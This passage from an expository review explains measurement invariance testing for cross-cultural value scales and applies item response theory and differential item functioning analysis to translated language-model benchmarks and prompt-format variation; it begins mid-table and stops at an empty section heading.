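| GYROval emancipative, Russian | 0.95 | about 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.4 |
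| GYROval secular, Russian | 0.90 | about 0.07 | 0.036 | 0.5 |

The GYROval gap is a rough figure that combines both axes for the 11 models, but the last column still suggests the most likely explanation. Changing the language usually moved a model by about the distance between models or more on the Political Compass, and by about half the distance between models on GYROval. The direction of the shifts also mattered. Nearly all the models moved the same way on GYROval's emancipative axis, which tends to preserve their order. On the Political Compass, GPT-3.5 moved to the right in Spanish while Mistral Large moved to the left.

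The Political Compass rankings are also fragile because they cover only five models. Moving one model from first place to last is enough to lower W from 1 to 0.50, and Mistral Large moved this way in Spanish. Rankings on that test are sometimes stable, however. The Spanish and French social rankings differ only in the order of one pair of models and have a W of 0.95, as high as GYROval's.

Didenko and colleagues instead favour the explanation that concrete scenarios are less sensitive to language than short questions about attitudes. In an earlier study, they asked short questions based on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, and the answers often varied more between languages than between models. But the two studies also used different models, languages and value dimensions, so the scenarios may not explain the difference in results.

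A study of Swiss referendums gives some evidence against this explanation. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote on 48 real proposals, using the government's own texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The proposals were concrete, yet consistency across the four languages ranged from 50 percent for Mistral Large to 98 percent for GPT-5.4. In German, GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 votes. It may have memorized the results from its training data, which would lead it to give the same answer in every language. Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers, may have lowered the consistency of other models.

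Concrete items are therefore not enough to make answers stable, and the results from voting-advice statements suggest they aren't always necessary. Neither study gave both the Political Compass and GYROval to the same models in the same languages, which would show how much the type of item matters.

### The same ranking with scores that can't be compared

Didenko and colleagues treat a stable ranking and a stable score as separate claims, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and a faulty Russian translation makes the obedient option look absurd in 20 of them. Every model then picks the emancipative option in those 20 and answers the other 80 as it did in English.

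| Model | Emancipative answers in English | Emancipative answers in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 84% |
| B | 60% | 68% |
| C | 40% | 52% |

Model C, for instance, picks the emancipative option in 32 of the 80 sound scenarios (40 percent) and in all 20 faulty ones, for a total of 52. The models rank the same in both languages, so tau and W are both 1. A company could safely use either version to find the most emancipative of the three.

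However, all three models would appear to become more emancipative in Russian, even though only the test has changed. C would appear to change most, because it chose the obedient option most often in English and so had the most answers that could switch away from it. Formal invariance tests are meant to detect this kind of problem from the pattern of answers to individual items.

Comparing different models across languages could even put them in the wrong order. Suppose a fourth model, D, scores 65 percent in English and 72 percent in Russian, while B scores 60 and 68 percent. Comparing D's English score with B's Russian score would make B seem more emancipative, although D scores higher in both languages.

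## How psychologists test whether a value scale means the same across countries

Tau and W did not reveal the fault in the made-up Russian translation, but comparing the answers scenario by scenario would have. Psychologists make this kind of comparison for questionnaires used in different countries. They split each answer into a part that comes from the person and a part that comes from the item, then check whether the item's part is the same in every country.

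### A model of a single answer

The usual model for one person's answer to one item is:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is a latent variable, such as how much tradition matters to the person. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word, and averages about zero over many people.

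Suppose the average trait is 3 in two countries and the item has a loading of 0.8 in both. The intercept is 1.0 in the first country and 1.5 in the second, perhaps because the second translation is worded more mildly and is easier to agree with. The average answers are:

first country: 1.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4

second country: 1.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.9

A researcher who compares these averages will conclude that the second country is half a point more traditional, although the two are equally traditional.

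Some comparisons are still valid. If older people have a trait level of 4 in both countries, their answers average 4.2 and 4.7, each 0.8 above that country's average. The researcher can correctly report that this gap is the same size in both countries, because subtracting one answer from another within a country removes the intercept.

Unequal loadings also spoil that comparison. If both intercepts are 1.0 but the loading is 0.8 in the first country and 0.4 in the second, people with a trait level of 3 answer 3.4 in the first country and 2.2 in the second, and people with a trait level of 4 answer 4.2 and 2.6. The same gap in the trait looks half as large in the second country.

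### Three levels of invariance

Psychologists test for these problems in a fixed order, and each level adds a requirement to the one before it.

| Level | What has to match between countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Whether the same traits appear in each country |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly a trait goes with other things, such as age or voting |
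| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

Configural invariance fails if, for example, valuing obedience in children goes with other traditional views in one country but is unrelated to them in another. Researchers then have no common trait to compare. *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* similarly describes the three levels as allowing researchers to use the same items, compare correlations and compare averages, respectively. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, state the standard view that a comparison of averages is meaningful and unbiased only if the scale has passed invariance tests.

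### Fitting the model to several countries at once

The usual test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. "Confirmatory" means the researcher specifies in advance which items measure which trait. Software then estimates the loadings, intercepts and trait averages that best reproduce the answers from all the countries together.

The researcher fits the model three times. In the first version, each country has its own loadings and intercepts. In the second, the loadings must be equal across countries, and in the third, the intercepts must be equal as well. These restrictions can't improve the fit, so the researcher checks how much each one worsens it.

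Suppose three items measure tradition, each with a loading of 0.8. The next table shows how much higher a second country's average answers would be in three situations.

| What differs in the second country | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait is 0.5 higher | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The intercept of item 3 is 0.5 higher | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three intercepts are 0.4 higher | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

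If the intercepts must be equal, only a difference in the trait can produce a gap between countries in the model, and that difference would raise all three answers. The model can't reproduce the second row, so its fit gets worse and the test detects the faulty item.

Researchers commonly use two indices of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated. It is 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity. It is 0 for a perfect fit, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as good.

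The psychologist Fang Fang Chen proposed the best-known cut-offs in 2007. For samples of more than 300, *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) summarises them as rejecting a level of invariance if the CFI falls by more than 0.01 from the previous level and the RMSEA also rises by more than 0.015. The older chi-square test is stricter, and in a survey of many thousands of people it will reject a model over differences too small to matter. All of these measure overall fit and can't be converted into the number of points by which a country's average is wrong.

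### When some items fail

Full scalar invariance is hard to reach with many countries, so methodologists have developed weaker standards.

Under partial invariance, the researcher lets the loadings or intercepts of the faulty items differ and keeps the rest equal. The usual minimum is two items per trait with equal loadings and intercepts. The comparison of averages then depends on the equal items, which could be as few as two on a five-item scale. Sokolov notes that a few studies have found partial invariance insufficient for meaningful comparisons.

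Approximate invariance allows every item to differ slightly between countries. The researcher specifies how large the differences are likely to be using a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution chosen before looking at the data. A prior variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95 percent of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. The scale passes if the model fits the data with this prior.

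Alignment, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, does not require any item to have the same loading or intercept in every country. It starts from the configural model and chooses the countries' trait averages and variances so that the remaining differences in loadings and intercepts are as small as possible overall. It tends to leave a few large differences rather than many moderate ones, so it suits a scale on which most items work alike across countries and a few clearly do not. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) covers alignment alongside methods that check single items for differential item functioning.

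### A shift shared by every item

The first and third rows of the table of gaps are identical, but they have different causes. In the first, people in the second country are more traditional. In the third, they are equally traditional but answer every item 0.4 points higher. Because both produce the same data, no test on these three items can distinguish these cases, however many people answer.

This is also true when the loadings differ. An item's average answer is its intercept plus its loading times the average trait, so raising the average trait by d has the same effect on the item averages as raising each intercept by its loading times d.

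By convention, researchers therefore fix the average trait at zero in one country and require the intercepts to match across countries, so the model attributes any gap that the items share to the trait. If a scale passes the scalar test, its items show a consistent gap, but that gap could still come from how people answer. Partial invariance has the same weakness for the items whose intercepts it keeps equal, and alignment usually treats a shift shared by most items as a difference in the trait.

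A milder translation of "agree strongly" or a habit of agreeing could quite plausibly raise the answers to every item. In an extreme example from Sokolov, two countries approve of something equally, but people in one prefer extreme answers and people in the other prefer moderate ones, so their averages on a four-point scale could approach 4 and 3. He adds that measured differences in response style between countries are often small.

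Researchers can detect part of such a shift when the items have different loadings. With loadings of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, a trait difference of 0.5 gives gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, so a uniform gap of 0.4 would fit a trait difference badly. Reverse-keyed items, here statements against tradition, are more useful because a habit of agreeing also raises the answers to them.

### The World Values Survey indices

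Researchers have long disputed whether scores on the two indices behind GYROval, secular and emancipative values, are comparable across countries, even for human respondents. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested these two indices and two older ones on data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the scores are mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few rich Western societies.

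Sokolov points out gaps in their test. When they tried to fit the model to all 98 countries at once, the software found no stable solution. They then compared four of the ten "cultural zones" defined by Christian Welzel, the political scientist who designed the emancipative index. Three of these zones contained only one country each. The researchers also had only 11 of the index's 12 items.

Sokolov tested all 12 items in all ten zones. The items form four groups of three:

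- Autonomy covers whether children should learn independence and imagination, and whether they should learn obedience.
- Choice covers whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable.
- Equality covers whether men should have priority in education, jobs and politics.
- Voice covers the priority of free speech and of giving people more say in government and at work.

The index failed at the configural level. In the 2010–2014 wave of the survey, every zone had at least one item with a loading below 0.30, the usual minimum, and some loadings were negative. Sokolov had to drop the free-speech item in five zones to get a solution, and the item about men's priority for scarce jobs in three Western zones. One reason may be that people rank the autonomy and voice items instead of rating them, and ordinary factor analysis isn't suited to rankings. But the equality items, which are ordinary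 agree-disagree statements, failed too.

Choice was the only group with high loadings everywhere, so Sokolov tested it further. Its CFI was 1.000 at the configural level, 0.911 with equal loadings, and 0.557 with equal loadings and intercepts. A model with one trait and three items has enough free parameters to fit any data exactly, so the first figure is uninformative. The other two fail Chen's cut-offs by a wide margin.

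With approximate invariance and a prior variance of 0.01, choice passed across the ten zones when divorce was the reference item, which sets the scale. With homosexuality as the reference, the model fitted only after the variance was raised to 0.05. That variance allows differences of up to about 0.44, which is a generous definition of "approximately equal" given that the reference item's loading is 1.

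The article states that choice is comparable across all the survey's countries, but its supplement shows that the model did not fit in the fourth wave until Sokolov removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The countries where the model fitted worst in the sixth wave also have Muslim majorities. In most of these countries, views on homosexuality had little connection with views on divorce and abortion.

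In the supplement, Sokolov also compared the countries' raw averages on choice with averages from the approximate model. The two correlated at between 0.905 and 0.935 in three of the four waves he examined, and at 0.817 in the fourth. Most countries would keep roughly the same position under either method, but two countries with similar scores could easily swap places.

### Schwartz's portraits

The questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of ten values has done better. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 short portraits of people, such as someone who thinks being creative is important. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. In *Bringing Values Back In*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) analysed answers collected from 39,596 people in 20 countries in 2002 and 2003.

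Three pairs of the ten values were too closely correlated to treat as separate traits: power and achievement, conformity and tradition, and universalism and benevolence. The researchers merged each pair, which left seven values and no separate score for tradition. They also let four items load on a second value, based on patterns in the data. The final model had a CFI of 0.91, but this was calculated on the same data they had used to adjust the model, which favors a good fit.

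Making the loadings equal left the CFI at 0.91, so metric invariance held. Making the intercepts equal lowered it to 0.82, and the researchers rejected scalar invariance. The RMSEA rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. On a strict reading of Chen's rule, these rounded figures would not be grounds for rejecting the model, because both indices must worsen by a set amount. A reader who looked only at the RMSEA would conclude, contrary to the researchers, that national averages are comparable.

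They concluded that surveys could use the scale to study how values relate to other attitudes in all 20 countries, but that comparisons of averages need a separate test for each group of countries. For Denmark and Spain, partial invariance held after they let five intercepts differ. These are the differences in the average importance of each value:

| Value | Higher in | Difference |
|---|---|---|
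| Security | Spain | 0.91 |
| Power and achievement | Spain | 0.42 |
| Universalism and benevolence | Spain | 0.12 |
| Conformity and tradition | Spain | 0.10 |
| Hedonism | Denmark | 0.40 |
| Self-direction | Denmark | 0.11 |
| Stimulation | neither | not significant |

The problem of shared shifts applies here because all 21 portraits describe someone who holds a value, and none is reverse-keyed. If Spaniards are more willing than Danes to say that a person is "like me", all their scores rise together. Spain's scores are about 0.15 higher on average, counting the difference in stimulation as zero. Subtracting that amount from each of Spain's scores would turn the two smallest Spanish leads, including the one for conformity and tradition, into Danish leads. It would still leave a large gap in security, and it would widen the Danish lead in hedonism. But the subtraction assumes that both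 countries care equally about values overall, which the data can't confirm either.

Another reason to doubt the gap in security is that only two portraits measure that value. A mistranslated word in one of them would probably make the answers to the two disagree, but no such disagreement would appear if both translations shifted answers in the same direction.

Later work used much more data and a looser standard. In *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, Davidov, Algesheimer and colleagues tested the same 21 portraits on 274,447 respondents from 15 countries that took part in all six rounds of the survey. They grouped the values into four broad categories. Openness to change and self-enhancement were approximately invariant in almost all rounds. Self-transcendence and conservation, which includes tradition, were approximately invariant only across some of the countries.

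### Solidarity and moral foundations

At least one scale in the European Values Study, whose questions Labat and colleagues put to language models, has similar problems. It measures "global solidarity" by asking how concerned people are about the living conditions of Europeans, immigrants and humanity. Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026), in *Context Matters*, describe an earlier analysis by Lomazzi in which a wider set of solidarity items reached only metric invariance. With alignment, too many parameters differed to compare averages reliably. The items about Europeans and immigrants caused most of the problems, probably because neither word has a fixed meaning. A respondent asked about immigrants might think of asylum seekers or of foreign colleagues.

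The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire did poorly on these tests. Its intercepts differed between American and Iranian respondents, and between Black and White Americans. Atari, Graham and colleagues published a replacement in *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), using data from 25 populations. The new questionnaire measures equality and proportionality separately, along with care, loyalty, authority and purity.

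The first of their three studies, with 3,360 people in five populations, developed the items. The second tested the questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 populations using several methods, including alignment. They concluded that it performs well across cultures. This is better evidence than most moral questionnaires have, but the second study averaged only about 205 people per population, so its estimates of each population's intercepts are fairly imprecise. Alignment also tolerates some items that differ between populations, so a result based on it doesn't establish full scalar invariance.

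### Does a low correlation between items matter?

So few scales pass the strict test that some researchers think the test is the problem. Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, replied to Alemán and Woods in 2016. Part of their argument, as Sokolov summarises it, is that factor analysis assumes the wrong kind of measure. It assumes a reflective measure, in which a trait causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. A formative measure is more like a decathlon score, which adds up ten performances whether or not good runners are also good throwers. Welzel and Inglehart say their index is formative, which would make weak correlations between its items irrelevant.

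If they are right, the failure at the configural level matters much less. But shifts in individual items can still distort a formative index. For example, a mistranslated question would distort a country's average. Sokolov also doubts that the index is formative, because researchers treat its parts as interchangeable signs of one underlying desire for freedom and would expect to estimate a country's score reasonably well with one part missing.

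### Can the limits of the scale cause a failure?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue instead, in *Non-invariance?*, that non-invariance arises largely from arithmetic, because answer scales have a top and a bottom and countries differ in their averages.

A questionnaire's upper limit can change the loadings even when people in two countries understand the question in the same way. Suppose five people in one country have views at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on some scale, and five in another have views at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If the questionnaire stops at 5, the second group answers 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Their answers hardly vary, which weakens the correlations between items and changes the loadings. This might be why Sokolov had to drop the item about men's priority for jobs in three Western zones, if nearly everyone there rejects it.

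Comparing averages still gives the wrong result in this example. The averages put the two countries in the right order, but the answers average 3.0 and 4.8, a gap of 1.8, when the true gap is 3 points. So the argument explains how some failures can occur without a difference in understanding, but it doesn't make the scores comparable.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered answer categories can handle averages near the end of a scale. Sokolov had used an estimation method designed for such categories, and the emancipative index still failed. Welzel and two colleagues repeated their position in 2023 in *Against the Mainstream*, which describes non-invariance as an artefact of differing averages. This seems too general, because the limits of a scale can't explain why people with the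 same mid-scale level of a trait answer two versions of an item differently.

### Do links with other variables prove that a score is valid?

Welzel judges a value measure mainly by what its scores predict. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel objects that scholars reject measures for weak internal coherence even when those measures are strongly linked to the things they should relate to. Welzel and Inglehart report that their value measures explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in indicators of development, cultural history and institutions across about 100 countries. They also argue that individual errors cancel out in a national average.

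Averaging many people's answers cancels out random errors, but not errors they all share. If a translation leads all 1,500 respondents in a country to answer half a point too high, their average is also half a point too high.

Shared errors can also create a link with another variable. Suppose four countries have exactly the same average trait, 3.0, but people in richer countries use the scale more generously:

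| Country | Wealth | True trait | Shift | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| B | 2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| C | 3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| D | 4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

The observed scores correlate perfectly with wealth, although the trait doesn't vary. A researcher who expected richer countries to score higher would take this as proof that the scale works. Meuleman and colleagues argue more generally that checking a scale against other variables already assumes that its scores are comparable, and they give two examples in which violations of this assumption substantially distort the conclusions. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree with Welzel that careless use of factor analysis can mislead, but they too warn that results consistent with the theory may still contain bias.

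Sokolov measured the distortion in one real case. Countries that score higher on choice tend to have fewer people willing to fight for their country. This correlation weakened somewhat, from −0.499 with raw averages to −0.443 with averages from his approximate model, but remained clear. He could do this only for choice, the part of the index that works best, so the distortion for the other parts may be larger.

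He also found that an index can predict an outcome well even when some of its parts add little to the prediction. Across 60 countries, the full index explained 68.5 percent of the variation in a measure of effective democracy, and two of its four parts, choice and equality, explained 66.1 percent alone. The high figure for the full index is therefore weak evidence that the other two parts, autonomy and voice, measure anything comparable across countries.

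A strong correlation across 100 countries is still evidence that the scores reflect something real, since unrelated errors would usually weaken it. But the correlation can be strong even when the scores for individual countries have large errors, so it is poor support for a claim that Spain scores higher than Denmark.

### Is the requirement suited to comparing cultures?

In *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) argue that measurement invariance arose from concern about fairness in tests used to make decisions about individuals. If an admissions test contains an item that is harder for one group than for equally able people in another, some applicants unfairly lose a place. Kusano and colleagues think research on cultures has different aims, and they propose validating a measure by how it relates to other variables at the group level.

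A national average can be biased even when nobody loses a university place because of it, and a method can be useful outside the setting it was developed for. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, used a simulation based on similar data to test the alternative of judging countries' scores by their correlations with outside indicators. Shifts in the items' intercepts generally made these correlations weaker and less stable. Shifts in the same direction as the trait inflated the correlations, while shifts in the opposite direction suppressed them. The size of a correlation therefore doesn't show whether the scores are sound. The commentary also argues that adjusting total scores for age, education and similar factors doesn't repair faulty items.

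The personality psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner worry, more practically, that the requirement holds back cross-cultural research. *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* cites Gardiner and colleagues for the view that researchers should skip the test. The Namibian study's researchers took a middle course. They first looked for a model that worked within each culture, then tested whether the models matched, and were prepared to drop items if the models did not.

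A rule that forbids comparing averages across 20 countries prevents researchers from addressing a question they can partly answer, as the Danish and Spanish figures show. But without the test, nobody knows which items give results out of line with the rest. Researchers could run the test and still report the comparison, along with how much it changes when they leave out the doubtful items. A difference between countries that remains without those items is more credible, although a shift shared by all the items would also remain.

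### Treating a failed test as a finding

*Don't let MI be misunderstood* proposes treating a failed test as something to explain. Researchers would diagram what might cause an item to behave differently, then include those causes in the model. Lomazzi and colleagues did something close to this for the solidarity scale. They found that three features of a country help explain why the intercepts of the items about immigrants and Europeans differ across countries: the number of immigrants arriving, how close its people feel to Europe, and its broader cultural values.

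They consider translation an unlikely cause because the European Values Study has high standards, but they didn't test different translations. Their data also cover only about 20 countries, which makes it hard to separate influences that tend to occur together.

Whether such a difference counts as bias depends on what the scale is meant to measure. In some Muslim-majority countries, people judge homosexuality separately from divorce and abortion. Sokolov attributes this to religion and law, and regards it as a real feature of opinion there. It is a measurement problem only if a researcher wants a single score for all three. Similarly, national averages on the solidarity scale may be usable despite the different intercepts if the aim is to measure concern for whichever immigrants live nearby. But if the scale is meant to measure concern for the same kind of person everywhere, a respondent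 thinking of refugees has answered a different question from one thinking of foreign engineers.

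## Checking translated benchmark items one by one for shifts between languages

Psychologists can test a questionnaire for invariance because hundreds or thousands of people answer it in each country. For a translated benchmark, a large set of language models can answer it instead. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) did this with about 100 models and two tests with answer keys.

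One test was MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in English and ten translations, which 102 models answered. The other was a 400-question version of Global-MMLU in seven languages, which 103 models answered. All were instruction-tuned, open-weight models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, from the top of a public leaderboard.

### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

Item response theory estimates the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly. Dhar and colleagues fitted three versions of it, each with one more property of the question than the last:

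one parameter: Pr(correct) = σ(θ − b)

two parameters: Pr(correct) = σ(a · (θ − b))

three parameters: Pr(correct) = c + (1 − c) · σ(a · (θ − b))

θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both in units called logits. The function σ turns the gap between them into a probability, which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, 73 percent when ability is one logit higher and 88 percent when it is two logits higher. Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Guessing, c, is the chance that even a very weak model gets the question right.

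Take a question with a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 2 and a guessing rate of 0.25, as one might expect with four answer options. These are the chances of success for a strong and a weak model:

| Version | Strong model (θ = 1) | Weak model (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 73% | 27% |
| With discrimination | 88% | 12% |
| With discrimination and guessing | 91% | 34% |

Discrimination corresponds to an item's loading in factor analysis, and difficulty is closely related to its intercept. If a translation is faithful, both should stay the same.

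### Difficulty carries over better than discrimination

The researchers estimated these properties separately in each language and compared the results using Kendall's W, which here measures how closely the languages agree in ranking the questions, not the models. On the maths test, W for difficulty was 0.54 with the one-parameter version and 0.53 with the two-parameter version. For discrimination, the two-parameter version gave only 0.19. W for guessing was 0.41.

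Eleven unrelated rankings would give an average W of only 0.09, so 0.54 is well above chance, although it would be close to chance for two rankings. The W for difficulty is equivalent to an average correlation of 0.50 between pairs of languages, and the W for discrimination to one of 0.10. Some pairs agreed much more than others, with difficulty rankings correlating at 0.72 for German and Russian but at 0.19 for French and Telugu.

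Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, so the low figure could have been noise. To check, Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and, within each language, estimated discrimination separately for each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61 on average, so a question's discrimination is fairly stable within a language but hardly carries over to another.

Another of their checks is less convincing. To see whether similar European languages had inflated the agreement, they removed all the Indo-European languages. W for difficulty on the maths test rose from 0.544 to 0.560, which they took as a sign that the agreement doesn't depend on those languages. But W tends to rise when there are fewer rankings, even if they agree no better. The average correlation between rankings, calculated from W, fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on the maths test and from 0.52 to 0.41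 on MMLU. The remaining languages still agree moderately, but the ones they removed had raised the average.

### Testing each question for a shift

Because W doesn't show which questions changed, the researchers tested each question for differential item functioning (DIF), a shift in one question that remains after allowing for the overall difference between two languages. They compared every other language with English, using the one-parameter version.

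The same models answered both versions, but they may be worse at maths in Swahili, and that would make every Swahili question look harder. The test therefore needs anchor items, which it assumes did not change. It has four steps, shown here with made-up difficulties for one problem:

1. Choose the anchors. Dhar and colleagues measured how much each question's difficulty rank varied across languages. The most stable quarter became the anchors, which on the maths test meant 63 of the 250 problems.
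2. Equate the scales. Suppose the anchors are on average 1.4 logits harder in Swahili than in English. The test attributes this to the models' weaker Swahili and subtracts it from every question.
3. Compute what remains. A problem with a difficulty of −0.5 in English and 2.0 in Swahili is 2.5 logits harder, so its own shift is 1.1 logits. A shift of that size cuts a 50 percent chance of success to 25 percent.
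4. Correct for multiple tests. With 187 problems left to test, about nine would look significant at the 5 percent level even if none had shifted. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold so that no more than about 5 percent of the flagged items should be false alarms.

### A third to a half of the tested questions shifted

On the maths test, an average of 48.3 percent of the tested problems shifted significantly relative to English, and the mean size of the shift was 1.14 logits. On MMLU, the figures were 31.8 percent and 1.50 logits. Swahili and Telugu had the highest rates on the maths test, at 63 percent each. Swahili also had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69 percent, while the other five languages were between 21 and 27 percent. Without Swahili, the MMLU average would be about 24 percent.

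These percentages leave out the anchors. If none of the 63 anchors on the maths test really shifted, the share falls to about 36 percent of all 250 problems.

The mean shifts are averages of absolute values, so they don't show whether questions became harder or easier, and estimation errors don't cancel out in them. With 102 models, the standard error of a single difficulty estimate is at least about 0.2 logits, so errors alone would produce a mean shift of more than 0.2 logits. The errors are probably larger on MMLU, which would explain why it had larger shifts but fewer significant ones. Error is still unlikely to account for most of the effect. Dhar and colleagues calculate that, for a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty, the flagged items' shifts change the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points.

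Difficulty rankings agreed better across languages in science and medicine (an average W of 0.65) than in other subjects (0.56), and the researchers conclude that these questions are more stable in translation. Yet STEM questions had the highest share of significant shifts, at 45.1 percent, while humanities had the lowest, at 23.5 percent. These results could both be right if STEM questions vary widely in difficulty, because a question can then become a logit harder without moving far in the ranking. In that case, a stable ranking is poor evidence that each question is equally difficult across languages.

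The researchers' practical aim was to shorten benchmarks by keeping only the most informative half of the questions. On MMLU, they chose questions using estimates from one language and tested the selection in another, on models left out of the estimation. Model rankings on the selected half correlated with those on the full test at 0.88 when they used the one-parameter version and at 0.78 when they used the two-parameter version. On the maths test, the one-parameter selection reached 0.95, but a random half does about as well, so this result gives little evidence about whether estimates from one language work in another.

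### Anchors chosen for their stability

The DIF results depend on the anchors, and a wrong choice can be badly misleading. In a hypothetical example from *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), two of five questions became easier in translation, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits, and the test uses the last one as its only anchor.

| Question | True shift | Shift with question 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
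| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | +0.8 | 0 |

The three sound questions now look harder, the most distorted one looks sound, and the respondents' average ability in the second language seems 0.8 logits higher than it is. Both columns predict exactly the same answers, so more data would not reveal the mistake.

With 63 anchors, one bad anchor has little effect. A change that the anchors share is a greater danger. If translation made every question one logit harder in Telugu, the questions would keep the same order of difficulty, and in the test the whole change would look like the models being weaker in Telugu.

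Stable rank is also an imperfect sign of stable difficulty. The hardest problem on a test can become even harder and keep its rank, while a small shift in difficulty can move a problem in the middle past many others. The anchors may therefore include too many very easy and very hard problems, whose difficulty is the least certain because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong.

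The researchers also used the same answers to choose the anchors and to run the test. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that selecting anchors from the data can raise the rate of false alarms above the intended level. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction doesn't account for this.

One alternative needs no anchors and picks the correction that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. In the one-parameter version, that correction is the median shift. In the five-question example the median is 0, which is correct. But as Wallin and Huang point out, this method replaces an assumption about particular items with one about the pattern of shifts. It works if most items are unaffected or the shifts are balanced, and it would fail if most of the Swahili problems had become harder than the rest.

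Repeating the test with several sets of anchors, including one that bilingual reviewers chose before seeing any results, would be more convincing. Questions that the test flagged every time would be good candidates for retranslation.

### What else could produce a shift

Some of the flagged shifts may come from the one-parameter version, which assumes equal discrimination for every question. Suppose that ability affects the models' answers half as much in Telugu as in English, perhaps because they misread many problems. Difficulties of −2 and 2 in English would then appear as −1 and 1 in Telugu, so the easy problem would seem one logit harder and the hard one a logit easier. Rescaling the whole test would remove both shifts, but subtracting an average doesn't. This is a real possibility because the two-parameter version fitted better in every language and subject.

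The formulas also give each model a single ability per language and subject. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that models can differ systematically in which questions they do better on. It adds a distance between each model and each question, with a shorter distance meaning a better chance of success. A translation that made a question harder for Llama models but not for Qwen models would produce such a difference, and a test on the average over all models could miss it.

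Dhar and colleagues didn't retranslate the flagged questions, so it is unknown how many of the shifts came from faults in the wording.

Their results may not apply to frontier models either. A shift of 1.14 logits lowers a 50 percent chance of success to 24 percent, but a 98 percent chance only to about 94 percent. Leading models solve nearly all school maths problems, so a real shift would rarely change their scores, and there would be too few wrong answers to detect it.

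At least for small models, the DIF results contradict Zhang and colleagues' assumption that each question keeps its difficulty in translation. This doesn't overturn their finding that local languages have an advantage on local knowledge, because it averages over many questions, and shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel. A general change in difficulty would still affect the average, and the DIF test can't detect one.

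Neither test contains native items. DIF testing needs the same question in both languages, so it can't be used on a question that exists only in Swahili. Researchers could still estimate such a question's difficulty on the common scale if the same models also answered the anchors in Swahili, but they would have no English version to compare it with.

### Prompt formats as groups

The total number of responses in the study matches one answer per model to each question in each language, so the data can't show how much a question's difficulty would change with a different prompt in the same language.

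PrismEval, a method from the University of Washington dissertation *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), measures this kind of change. It treats each prompt configuration as a group, much as survey researchers treat countries. A configuration might be a particular order or format of the answer options. The dissertation applied PrismEval to the answers of five open-weight models under 6,005 configurations. The data come from *DOVE*, in which Habba, Arviv and colleagues collected models' answers to benchmark questions under thousands of prompt variations.

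Testing each question separately in 6,005 groups would require far too many estimates. PrismEval instead estimates a general effect for each feature of the prompt, such as the order of the options, and looks for shifts in single tasks that these general effects don't explain. It also accounts for how a prompt can change both how hard a task is and how capable a model appears.

Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks had unusual shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. This result is much milder than the one for translation, and might mean that changing the language disturbs individual questions more than changing the format does. But the two studies used different models, tasks and statistical methods, and PrismEval's method shrinks small shifts towards zero.

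Researchers could add language to PrismEval as another prompt feature. If a question shifted between English and Swahili under every format, they could rule out format as the cause. If it shifted just as much between two English formats, they would have little reason to attribute the shift to translation.

### Graded answers in place of correct ones

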